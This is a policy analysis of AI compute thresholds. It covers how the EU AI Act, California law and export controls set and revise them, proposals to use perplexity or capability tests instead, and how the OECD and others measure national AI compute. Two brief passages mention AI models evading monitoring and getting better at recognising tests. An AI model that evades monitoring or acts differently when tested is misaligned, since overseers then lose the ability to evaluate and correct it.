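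Later counts are a better check, although incomplete. Epoch AI had found about 30 models above 10^25 by April 2025, six of them from the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the median forecast of 45 but within the interval. Two models had already passed 10^26, compared with a forecast of three to eleven by December.

By December 2026, no model with a published estimate had passed 10^27, which is also within the interval. But about half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no estimate, and many of those are the newest leading models, so nobody can say with confidence whether the forecast for 10^26 is on track. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that outsiders who infer training compute from a model's abilities may overcount the models above 10^26.

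Kumar and Manning also tested thresholds tied to the largest training run so far. If the law covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, their median forecast is that it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, rather than a rising number as with a fixed threshold. The forecast is uncertain, with intervals ranging from 6 to 35.

A steady caseload would help a regulator plan its staffing, but it would not ensure that the law covered the right models. A tenth of GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as California's threshold, so the rule would probably miss most of the same Claude models. The threshold would also rise sharply if one company did an unusually large training run, which would release other developers from the law even though their models had not changed. Such a rule makes sense if the risk comes from being near the frontier,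 but a level of ability that is dangerous in itself remains dangerous after the frontier advances.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then head of a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk. Smaller models often outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier, and a model's performance depends heavily on data quality and on what developers do after the main training run. Hooker also thought that governments were overestimating how well anyone can predict which capabilities will appear at a given scale. A threshold chosen in advance may therefore not correspond to any particular danger.

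Sastry and colleagues, who generally favour using compute in regulation, warned that narrow models trained with little compute, such as specialised military AI, could still have dangerous capabilities.

Shortly before Hooker's paper appeared, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds, but only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. In their view, regulators should use other evidence to decide what a developer has to do. Compute works as a first filter because outsiders can verify it and developers know it early.

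Using a compute threshold as a first filter only partly answers Hooker's criticism. If the filter selects a harmless model, a second assessment can release it after wasting some time and money, but a dangerous model that falls below the threshold never gets a second assessment. The case for a first filter is therefore strongest when the threshold is low and the initial duties are light, such as a short notification. It is weaker when developers face expensive obligations as soon as they cross the threshold, because legislators then have a good reason to set it high.

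Anthropic's disclosure is the strongest recent evidence for Hooker's side because it shows that frontier models can fall below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. It is much weaker evidence against the 10^25 threshold. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to cover more Claude models, and still described compute as an important foundation of AI development. But on the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress, a model equivalent to one that took 10^26 FLOP to train in late 2026 would need only about 10^25 by early 2029.

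### Perplexity and other yardsticks

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that responds to better algorithms. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The calculation uses the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

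log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower values are better. A more efficient pre-training method lowers a model's perplexity with the same amount of compute.

Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI systems well enough. He expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 but did not know what they would be, so Hooker's point about prediction also applies to perplexity.

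OpenAI also published the scores of 13 of its models on a set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The set of test code was small, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports Toby Ord's concern that the sudden change might be an artefact of the measurement. It also notes that GPT-4 scored similarly to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later and which was far more capable.

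Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own results and called perplexity an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Perplexity does not register reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to write code or solve problems. Developers could also change the score by adjusting their training material or the test format. And a limit on pre-training would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

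oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the figures behind the first drawback. The table compares OpenAI models' log-perplexity with their scores on an index of overall capability.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical perplexity but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

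Comparing companies is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 1.8. The model that splits the word into two tokens averages 0.9 per token, while the one that splits it into three averages 0.6 and appears much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to use the same test text. Each currently tests on its own code, so only the trends are comparable.

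A fixed perplexity limit would become outdated too. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

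Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for development cost and compute, because a developer can often use less compute by spending more money, or spend less by using more compute. For example, replacing text written by people with machine-generated text saves money but adds a lot of computing. A cost threshold would not solve the problem of better algorithms, however, because they reduce cost as well as compute.

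Kaplan favours combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research. These relate much more directly to the dangers that regulators worry about, and can reflect gains from reinforcement learning and longer inference. But developers can apply them only once they have a model to test, and Pachocki expects future models to get better at recognising tests. Regulators who want notice before a powerful model exists must still rely on a forecast, and training compute is the easiest of these quantities to forecast.

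## Methods for keeping a measure up to date

Regulators who use training compute as a forecast have to correct their thresholds from time to time, because developers train larger models and also find ways to train good models with less compute. These trends call for opposite corrections. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect "the state of the art". It lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of relevant developments, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower the threshold.

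### Why the purpose has to come first

A regulator who wants to examine only the most advanced models has to raise the compute threshold as the largest training runs grow. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts that growth at four- to five-fold a year. The threshold has to fall if the regulator instead wants to examine every model capable of a particular harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because better algorithms let developers reach that capability with less compute.

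In the table, both regulators start with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The table assumes that the largest runs grow four-fold a year and that the compute needed for a given capability falls three-fold a year, the slowest estimate Barnett cites.

| Years later | Threshold that follows the largest models | Threshold that follows a fixed capability | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
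| 1 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 144 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1,728 |

After three years, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would use 1/64 of the compute needed to fall under the first rule, but 27 times the compute needed to fall under the second.

People who want the EU threshold changed have different aims. Erben and colleagues, external experts writing for the Commission's research centre, would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They worry about the regulator's workload, and their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments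 to be able to halt dangerous training runs. They would adjust the limit whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed, which in practice means lowering it.

The Act partly supports both directions. It defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests a rising threshold. But the extra duties exist because of systemic risk, and a model doesn't become safer when a competitor trains a larger one. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise the threshold only if the aim is to limit the number of models covered, because it lets more developers afford 10^25 FLOP without changing what they can achieve with that much compute.

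Lowering a threshold can also bring in older, weaker models. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023 is probably much weaker than one trained with the same amount in 2026, but a threshold of 3 × 10^24 would cover both. Erben and colleagues therefore treat a reduction as a last resort, and note that it might require a rule about development dates, which would complicate the law. That complication seems fairly small. The lower threshold could apply only to models whose training began after the change, although officials would still have to decide when an updated old model counts as a new one.

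### Describing a function instead of a component

Legislators can reduce the need for revision by describing what a technology does instead of naming its parts. Lawyers call this technology neutrality, although Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, pointed out that people use the term in several different senses. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, distinguish three: treating technologies that do the same job alike, writing laws that last, and leaving the market to choose which technologies succeed. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have a commercial interest in how the EU regulates AI, supported the project behind their paper.

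The EU's 2002 telecoms directive defined a communications network by its function, as a system that carries signals by electromagnetic means, whatever the type of information. This definition has covered new kinds of network ever since. The directive also defined a communications service by its function, as one that consists "wholly or mainly" of conveying signals, but this definition didn't last. It suited ordinary telephone companies, whereas internet calling services such as Skype did the same job for callers while relying on other companies' networks.

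Meyers and colleagues report that such services fell outside the definition, and that the unequal rules caused constant complaints. Even that boundary was uncertain, and in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SkypeOut, which connects users to ordinary phone numbers, was a communications service under the old directive. By then legislators had removed the distinction in a new code, adopted sixteen years after the original definition. Both definitions described functions, but the one that failed depended on how a call travelled, which mattered little to callers.

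Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, uses car brakes to show how general a law should be. A law requiring anti-lock brakes favours one technology. A law requiring cars to stop within a set distance on a wet road treats all existing brakes alike, but would be unfair to a future car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off obstacles. A duty to preserve human life would cover any invention, but manufacturers wouldn't know what to build. Bennett Moses recommends basing a law on the most general goal that still works in practice.

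A rule about AI models can be written at similar levels:

| The rule covers models that | It goes out of date when | To know whether it applies, a developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| took more than 10,000 H100s to train | developers change chips | a count of chips |
| took more than 10^25 FLOP to train | algorithms or types of arithmetic change | an estimate of operations |
| match the most advanced models | the available tests stop working | test results for its own and competitors' models |
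| could cause serious harm | rarely | the opinion of a regulator or court |

How technology-neutral a rule can be and still work depends on the tools available. When the United States passed the Radio Act in 1927, the only way to prevent interference was to give each transmitter its own frequency. Engineers later found ways to share frequencies, which weakened the reason for the rule, but legislators couldn't have written a workable neutral version at the time. Compute thresholds are in a similar position, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

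Critics object that vague wording lasts only because it leaves the decision to whoever interprets it later. Leenes, who studies technology regulation at Tilburg University, describes how the Dutch Supreme Court applied an old theft law to electricity. The court reasoned that the law protected people's assets, and that electricity counts as one because it has value and can be controlled and transferred. Legislators didn't have to amend the law, but the judges made a choice that its drafters had never considered.

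*Rethinking Technology Neutrality* calls neutral drafting "often self-defeating". Legislators built copyright law around technology-neutral rules for four decades and still had to revise it repeatedly. The article recommends writing rules for known technologies and letting courts and agencies decide whether to extend them. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) points out that vague rules can also be harder on small companies, because they may have to guess which technology will satisfy the regulator. Some rules address this by listing examples that comply.

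As critics rightly say, someone has to interpret a law's wording, but legislators can choose who. Bennett Moses would have legislators set the goal and leave the details to an agency with technical experts, which can change its rules faster than a parliament can. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, sees a trade-off between laws that last and laws that give people certainty, and suggests combining abstract and concrete rules at different levels and evaluating them periodically. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword writes of keeping regulation "connected" to a technology, a task that continues after the law is passed.

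The AI Act needed both kinds of rule. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include ChatGPT, but most duties in the original proposal depended on a system's intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single use. Legislators therefore added separate rules for such models, including the compute threshold. Meyers and colleagues criticise the threshold as a departure from neutrality and want the Commission's AI Office to reconsider it. Without some special provision, though, the Act would have required little of the companies that train the largest models.

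### Keeping the numbers outside the main law

Legislators can put a principle in the law and leave the numerical threshold to an annex or guidelines, which officials can replace more easily. The AI Act describes a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform. The Commission added a threshold in guidelines in July 2025, about two weeks before the duties began. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the Commission chose 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language or turn text into images or video. Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 models at that level.

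Officials can also define one threshold as a fraction of another, as the same guidelines do for companies that modify existing models. Out-Law News reports that the limit for systemic-risk models is a third of the main 10^25 FLOP threshold, so doubling that threshold would presumably double the limit too.

The EU's export controls show that an annex can work for years. The regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, stays largely the same while the Commission replaces the annex that lists controlled items roughly once a year. On 8 September 2025, the Commission adopted an update that added quantum computers. The new list took effect on 15 November, less than ten weeks later but fourteen months after the United States introduced its own control on quantum computers.

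This method fails if nobody writes the annex. The AI Act relies on European standards bodies to work out the technical details for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Partly for that reason, legislators amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. By October 2026 the bodies had published only one of the standards.

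A provisional threshold avoids a gap while regulators write their own. The 2023 US executive order on AI applied its thresholds only until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, which the department then had to update regularly. Less than a year later, the department proposed keeping the threshold for models at 10^26 operations but raising the link speed that defines a large cluster from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. The proposal also excluded sparsity from a cluster's rated computing speed. President Trump revoked the order before the proposal became final.

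### Power to amend the threshold

Article 51 lets the Commission change the compute threshold through a delegated act, without a new vote on the whole law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object and can extend that by another three. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that delegated acts can change only "non-essential" parts of a law. Replacing 10^25 with another number is clearly a non-essential change, but replacing FLOP with a different unit might not be.

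The Commission has had this power since August 2024. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that it would brief governments that September on plans for an update. LexisNexis lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass 10^25 FLOP. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in late 2026.

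The Commission updates the dual-use list by delegated act every year, so the procedure is unlikely to explain the delay. Those updates mostly adopt controls that governments have already agreed on elsewhere, whereas for the AI threshold the Commission has to choose between a higher number that would help local firms and a lower one that would keep up with better algorithms.

Erben and colleagues would have a permanent expert body assess the threshold continuously. Its staff would build up expertise and could react quickly to a breakthrough. However, the body would need a substantial budget, and developers could face new duties at short notice. A company might time its announcements to influence the next change. Elected politicians would have less say, although Parliament can still block a delegated act.

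An expert panel also needs a way to choose the new number. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a broad set of capability tests. If a new model used a third of an older model's training compute and matched its scores, the panel would have grounds to cut the threshold to a third of its previous value. They would add a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The panel would have to replace tests that became too easy. It could then compare models tested before and after the change only by running some models on both the old and new tests.

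### Scheduled reviews and expiry dates

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess every year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them. It can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The first assessment is due by 1 January 2027, so there is no record yet of how legislators respond.

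Casper and colleagues recommend much more frequent updates, quarterly or every six months, to both the thresholds and the rules for counting compute. Erben and colleagues warn that a fixed timetable lets companies plan their projects around it and can be too slow when the technology changes suddenly.

Even a six-month interval between reviews requires a forecast. Suppose the largest run is 10^27 FLOP and a regulator wants to cover models within a factor of ten of the largest. At four-fold annual growth, the largest run will reach 2 × 10^27 FLOP by the next review. The regulator can set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, which will be too low by the next review, or at 2 × 10^26, which is too high at the beginning.

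US officials followed a six-month schedule for computer exports in 2000, announcing threshold increases in February and August. A duty to review doesn't oblige anyone to act on the result, so some legislators have considered thresholds that expire. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency replace its initial threshold of 10^26 operations in January 2027. If the agency had missed that date, the old threshold would have stayed in force until it acted, so a late decision could not have left the law without one.

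Expiry dates don't guarantee a serious review either. The Export Administration Act, the law behind the US computer controls, expired in August 2001, and Congress didn't pass a permanent replacement until 2018. In the meantime, presidents kept the controls in force by renewing a declaration of national emergency every year. The change from CTP to APP took place under these emergency powers.

### Thresholds that follow the frontier automatically

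A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run would update without a new decision whenever a larger run became known. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that it would also give a regulator a fairly steady number of models to examine. Erben and colleagues object that developers would find it hard to plan, that the threshold would not account for better algorithms, and that leading companies could influence it through what they disclose.

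For example, if a company announced a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and no longer cover a competitor's model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A company could also keep a large run secret to keep smaller competitors covered. Basing the threshold on the third-largest run would reduce any single company's influence, but officials would still rely on estimates for models whose developers disclose little.

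The US AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 included a different kind of relative rule. It controlled exports of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted those less powerful than the best model anyone could download. The reasoning, similar to that behind the computer thresholds of the 1990s, was that there is little point in restricting something when a better version is freely available. The government announced the framework's withdrawal before companies had to comply with most of it, so this rule was never really tested.

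### Replacing the unit and joining the records

When the unit itself ranks machines badly, officials have to replace it, which can take years. Officials switched from MTOPS to APP more than five years after GAO's criticism. They had to raise the APP threshold as well, although they had hoped a better unit would spare them continuous reviews.

A new unit also interrupts the historical record. To connect the two series, statistical offices usually measure the same thing in both units during an overlap period. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips measures 100 in the old unit and 250 in the new one in the overlap year. The conversion factor is 2.5, so an earlier figure of 20 becomes 50. The joined series still shows five-fold growth, from 50 to 250.

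This works only if the earlier stock would have had the same conversion factor. Suppose the old unit is 16-bit speed and the new one is speed in the shortest floating-point format each chip supports. An H200 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its factor is 2. A B300 is six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, so its factor is 6. The stock in the overlap year could look like this:

| Stock | Old unit | New unit |
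|---|---:|---:|
| H200s, overlap year | 87.5 | 175 |
| B300s, overlap year | 12.5 | 75 |
| Total, overlap year | 100 | 250 |
| Earlier year, converted at 2.5 | 20 | 50 |
| Earlier year, recalculated from the chips | 20 | 40 |

In the earlier year the country had only H200s, so the correct figure is 40. The joined series overstates the old stock by 25% and shows five-fold growth instead of 6.25-fold. If B300s had made up half of the stock's 16-bit speed in the overlap year, the factor would have been 4 and the error would have been 100%.

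The same mistake can distort comparisons between countries. The common factor of 2.5 would overstate past totals for a country that had only ever owned H200s and understate them for one that had only ever owned B300s. Officials can avoid this by recording the number of chips of each model, which lets them recalculate earlier years in any new unit. If they have kept only totals, they should at least publish both units for several years and mark where the series changes. The odd conversions from MTOPS to APP in 2006 had a similar cause.

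### Adjusting for quality

Statisticians have a similar problem with computer prices. If this year's machine costs as much as last year's but is twice as fast, buyers get more for their money, but a simple price comparison shows no change. Until 1985, the US national accounts treated computer prices as constant. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the accounts, then worked with IBM to introduce a "hedonic" index, which estimates how much buyers pay for each of a machine's features. For processors, the features were speed and memory.

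Suppose a statistician studies last year's prices and finds that they fit this formula, in which each ratio compares the new machine with the old one:

expected price ratio = (speed ratio)^0.6 × (memory ratio)^0.3

If a new machine has twice the speed and 1.5 times the memory of the old one, the formula gives 2^0.6 × 1.5^0.3, or about 1.71. At last year's prices, the new machine would have cost 71% more than the old one. If it actually costs 20% more, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by about 30%, since 1.20 ÷ 1.71 is about 0.70.

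An index of national compute could use the same method to combine arithmetic speed, memory and interconnect. Buyers' choices would set the weights, so officials wouldn't have to decide how much bandwidth is worth a given number of FLOP/s. The weights could change as people ran more AI agents and paid more for memory.

However, an AI chip's price reflects shortages, the maker's market power and export controls as well as the chip's usefulness. A chip designed to fit an export limit might sell for a high price in China because buyers there can't get anything better. Google uses many of its own TPUs internally, so some important chips have no ordinary sale price. A hedonic index measures what customers value, so it is reasonable for planning but unsuitable for deciding which models are dangerous.

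A chained index compares each year with the one before, using recent weights, and multiplies the yearly changes together. The US national accounts have used chained indexes since 1996, partly because valuing new computers at old, much higher prices exaggerated economic growth. Chaining makes growth rates more accurate, but the parts no longer add up exactly to the total. In a chained index of world compute, the countries' figures might not sum to the world figure, which would confuse readers who expect each figure to be a simple share of the total.

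### How often to revise

Planners can revise a statistical series every year as long as they also recalculate the earlier figures. Developers need a threshold to be more stable because it determines their legal duties. Erben and colleagues estimate that a typical training run lasts two to six months, so quarterly revisions could change the rules once or twice during a run. They propose a minimum period between changes, with an emergency procedure for breakthroughs, and published, non-binding forecasts of future thresholds.

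Regulators could also lock in the threshold that applies to a main training run when the developer commits chips and money to it. Erben and colleagues already recommend that developers notify the regulator at that point, because developers have a good estimate of the run's total compute by then. Developers might rush to commit before a threshold falls, so the regulator would need evidence that the run was ready to start.

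Changes to the counting rules need the same safeguards. Counting repeated calculations can raise a model's total by a third, which has the same effect on coverage as cutting the threshold by a quarter. If officials revise the counting rules every three months but leave the threshold alone, developers' duties are still unstable.

Records from before and after a revision are easier to compare if developers report their estimated compute, how they counted it and which number formats they used, because officials can then apply the new threshold to old models. If the threshold were revised between 2025 and 2028, a register that recorded only whether each model exceeded it would group models from those years that had met different criteria.

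Longer notice is more important when a threshold falls, because companies that had planned to stay below it take on new duties. But if the aim is to cover a fixed level of danger, the new threshold can become too high during the notice period. If the compute needed to reach that level of danger falls three-fold a year, a threshold that was right when officials announced it will be three times too high when it takes effect a year later, or ten times too high if the compute needed falls ten-fold a year.

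## Completeness against ease of use in national compute measurement

Officials need chip-by-chip records to recalculate old totals, and the same records would let them report memory, networks and ownership as well as speed. But each extra indicator takes time to collect, leaves more gaps in the data and makes the result harder for non-specialists to read.

The OECD initially hoped for a very simple measure. VentureBeat's *Why the OECD wants to calculate the AI compute needs* reports that Karine Perset, an administrator at its AI Policy Observatory, said a single national metric would let economists look for links between compute investment and, for example, income inequality. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, went much further towards completeness by dividing the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, but they acknowledge that this much complexity is difficult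 for any country to capture.

The share of countries with complete data falls quickly as indicators are added. If each indicator is available for 90% of countries and the gaps are unrelated, 73% of countries have complete data for three indicators (0.9^3), but only 5% do for 28, the number in the OECD's newest AI index. Real gaps tend to occur in the same countries, so the loss is smaller, but the OECD still has to estimate missing values for its index.

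### How little data existed in 2022

The OECD's expert group ran a public survey on AI compute in March and April 2022. Of the 118 participants who responded fully or partially, 78 answered a question about whether they measured their AI compute.

| Answer | Share of the 78 |
|---|---:|
| Yes, with metrics and tools in place | 27% |
| Somewhat, but not regularly | 22% |
| No | 31% |
| Don't know | 20% |

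Only about 21 respondents therefore had proper measurements. Of the 77 who answered a question on costs, 37% didn't know what share of their organisation's budget went to AI compute.

The survey asked organisations about their own machines, and only a fifth of respondents worked in government, so 27% is not the share of countries that measured national compute. Organisations that already measured their compute were probably more likely to respond, which would make the figure too high. The share may have risen since, because the survey took place before the release of ChatGPT. Still, a national total based on asking organisations in 2022 would have been mostly guesswork.

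### Counting cloud regions

The OECD's cloud method avoids surveys. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* lists three kinds of operator that run most AI compute: government-funded facilities, private companies with their own clusters, and public cloud providers, which rent to anyone. The method covers only public cloud providers, partly because small firms and universities can use their services and partly because they publish more information.

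Researchers use public websites and customer pages to find each provider's cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centres in one area. They note which AI chips each region offers and count the regions in each country. The full method covers nine providers that together receive over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services.

Recording which types of chip are available in each region is cheap, and anyone can check the results. However, it doesn't measure how many chips there are, so a region with 100 H100s counts the same as one with 100,000.

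A pilot in October 2023 covered six providers. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), found 187 regions in 39 economies, with 101 of the regions in OECD countries. By coincidence, the number of regions worldwide that offered the GPUs they were looking for was also 101. Thirteen OECD countries had chips suitable for training advanced models. Four more, Chile, Mexico, Switzerland and Turkey, had chips suitable only for running them. The other 21 members had neither kind.

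Finland was one of the 21, although it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. The count excluded LUMI because it is not a public cloud. The pilot also left out Google's TPUs and other custom chips, which were harder to track.

To learn about chip quantities, the researchers interviewed ten experts, including three from large cloud companies. None would or could give figures, but they generally agreed that US regions had more of any given chip than regions elsewhere. The real differences between countries are therefore probably larger than the count shows.

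The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that a later count by the same researchers covered nine providers and found specialised AI data centres in 32 countries, while the pilot had found GPUs in 30. Two countries may have gained AI chips in the meantime, or the three providers added since the pilot may already have had chips there in 2023.

### Sorting chips into four tiers

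The OECD has since automated the count with software that queries each provider's systems for a list of availability zones, which are subdivisions of regions, and the chips available in each. The OECD then sorts the chips into four tiers. In the table below, fine-tuning means training an existing model further.

| Tier | Training | Fine-tuning | Inference | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | NVIDIA A100, H100, B300 |
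| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | NVIDIA V100, A10, L4 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | NVIDIA T4, AWS Inferentia |
| 4 | No | No | No | NVIDIA P100, P4 |

Each zone takes the tier of its best chip, and zones without GPUs form a fifth group. The OECD reports the share of each country's zones in each tier. These shares can mislead. Suppose a country has four zones, two of them in Tier 1. If a provider opens two more zones for ordinary business software, the Tier 1 share falls from 50% to 33%, although the country still has both Tier 1 zones.

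The automated version covers seven providers so far. Huawei was in the pilot but is now only listed for future updates, so China's old and new figures differ in the providers they cover as well as in date. The unit counted has also changed from regions to zones. The OECD advises caution when comparing versions, but its overview page, *AI Compute*, still describes the count of regions.

The tiers themselves create a larger problem over time. The OECD now places the V100 in a tier it considers unfit for training and the P100 in one it considers unfit for any AI work. Yet OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, and in 2017 Google researchers trained the first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, on eight P100s. Those chips can still do everything they did then, but developers now want to train much larger models. "Capable of training" therefore means something like "capable of training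 a competitive model today". The OECD bases its ratings on documented capabilities and expert advice and gives no numerical cut-off.

The pilot's data show how much depends on the cut-off:

| Oldest chip accepted for training | Countries and territories with training compute | OECD members among them |
|---|---:|---:|
| V100 | 30 | 17 |
| A100 | 17 | 13 |
| H100 | 2 | 2 |

All three rows describe the same machines in the same month.

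If a chart covering several years uses the ratings that applied at the time, a country whose V100s drop from Tier 1 to Tier 2 appears to lose its training compute, even if every chip is still running. If the chart applies today's ratings to the past instead, every NVIDIA chip on the list that was available in early 2020 falls below Tier 1, even though OpenAI announced GPT-3 soon afterward.

The first chart would show whether a country is keeping up with the frontier, and the second whether it had hardware useful by today's standards. Both are worth knowing, and the OECD could publish both charts if it recorded the chips in each zone and kept a dated copy of every tier list.

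The current list also has some inconsistencies:

- Google's TPU v3 appears twice, once in Tier 1 and once in a lower tier. A zone where it is the best chip could receive either rating.
- The A40 is in Tier 1 and the A30 is in Tier 2. By NVIDIA's specifications, the A30 has faster 16-bit arithmetic and faster memory, though the A40 has twice as much memory.
- NVIDIA launched the P4 and P40 in 2016 specifically to run AI models, but both are in Tier 4.

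Tier 1 is also very broad. A B300 is about 15 times as fast as an A40 at 16 bits, but a zone gets the same rating for either.

### Indices with many indicators

The OECD.AI Index covers far more than compute, with 28 indicators across five policy areas. The OECD released it in February 2026 to track how well countries are carrying out its recommendation on AI (OECD, 2026). Staff estimate missing values, convert each indicator to a common scale, assign weights and combine the results. The OECD planned to include data from the cloud count, so an error in the chip tiers could affect an overall score whose readers never look at the tiers.

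Converting figures to a common scale can hide progress. One widely used formula is:

score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

If the lowest country has no compute and the leader has 100 units, a country with 40 units scores 0.40. If that country doubles its compute to 80 units while the leader reaches 400, its score falls to 0.20. The score is useful for judging relative position, but a minister might conclude from the fall that the country's compute had shrunk.

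The results also come out late. According to NRAT (2026), a Ukrainian research repository, the edition published in 2026 gives results for 2023 and 2024. The total speed of the world's AI chips grew about 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so most of today's capacity is newer than the data.

The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, concentrated on compute but defined it broadly, including quantum computers and machines that do no AI work. The World Bank has adopted this definition. For the institute's *State of Compute Access* (2023), the research firm Omdia audited 55 countries on 25 indicators in seven categories. The indicators also cover skills, power cuts and undersea cables, so they describe what a country needs to build up its compute as well as how much it has.

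A year later, the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) extended the study to 67 countries. Staff dropped seven indicators after finding that they either closely matched other indicators or had little influence on compute. They added four, including the availability of clean energy, so the total appears to be 22.

Dropping indicators that track others is a sensible way to shorten a list, but the indicators can later diverge. The 16-bit and 64-bit speeds of NVIDIA's leading chips both rose for years, until the Blackwell generation raised 16-bit speed and cut 64-bit speed. Anyone who had stopped collecting 64-bit speeds as redundant would have missed the drop.

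Server counts have a similar weakness. In 2023 the institute put the United States at 29.3 million servers and China at 15.8 million. By 2024 it reported that Switzerland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Canada were replacing large numbers of inefficient servers with fewer machines designed for AI. A country that does this can increase its AI compute while its server count falls.

Indices often share data, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence. The OECD's 2023 review found that the Global AI Index from Tortoise Media and the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights both used the Top500 list to assess infrastructure. Supercomputer owners choose whether to submit their machines to that list, and the Tony Blair Institute reported in 2024 that China was refusing to declare new supercomputers. Any index that relied on the list would have understated China's capacity.

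### National totals and electrical power

China's government prefers to measure national compute as a single total. In October 2023, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other government bodies set a target of more than 300 exaFLOP/s (3 × 10^20 operations per second) by 2025, with AI computing making up 35%. This total is easy to track from year to year, but it combines very different machines and depends on the number format used to measure speed. If officials switched from 32-bit to 16-bit speeds, the reported total for the same H200 chips could rise almost fifteenfold.

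Measuring compute by electrical power avoids the question of formats. Every data centre needs power, and megawatts apply equally to every kind of chip. The Tony Blair Institute reported in 2024 that US companies had announced 5,796 megawatts of data centres for the next three years, more than the known plans of all the other countries in the study combined, excluding China.

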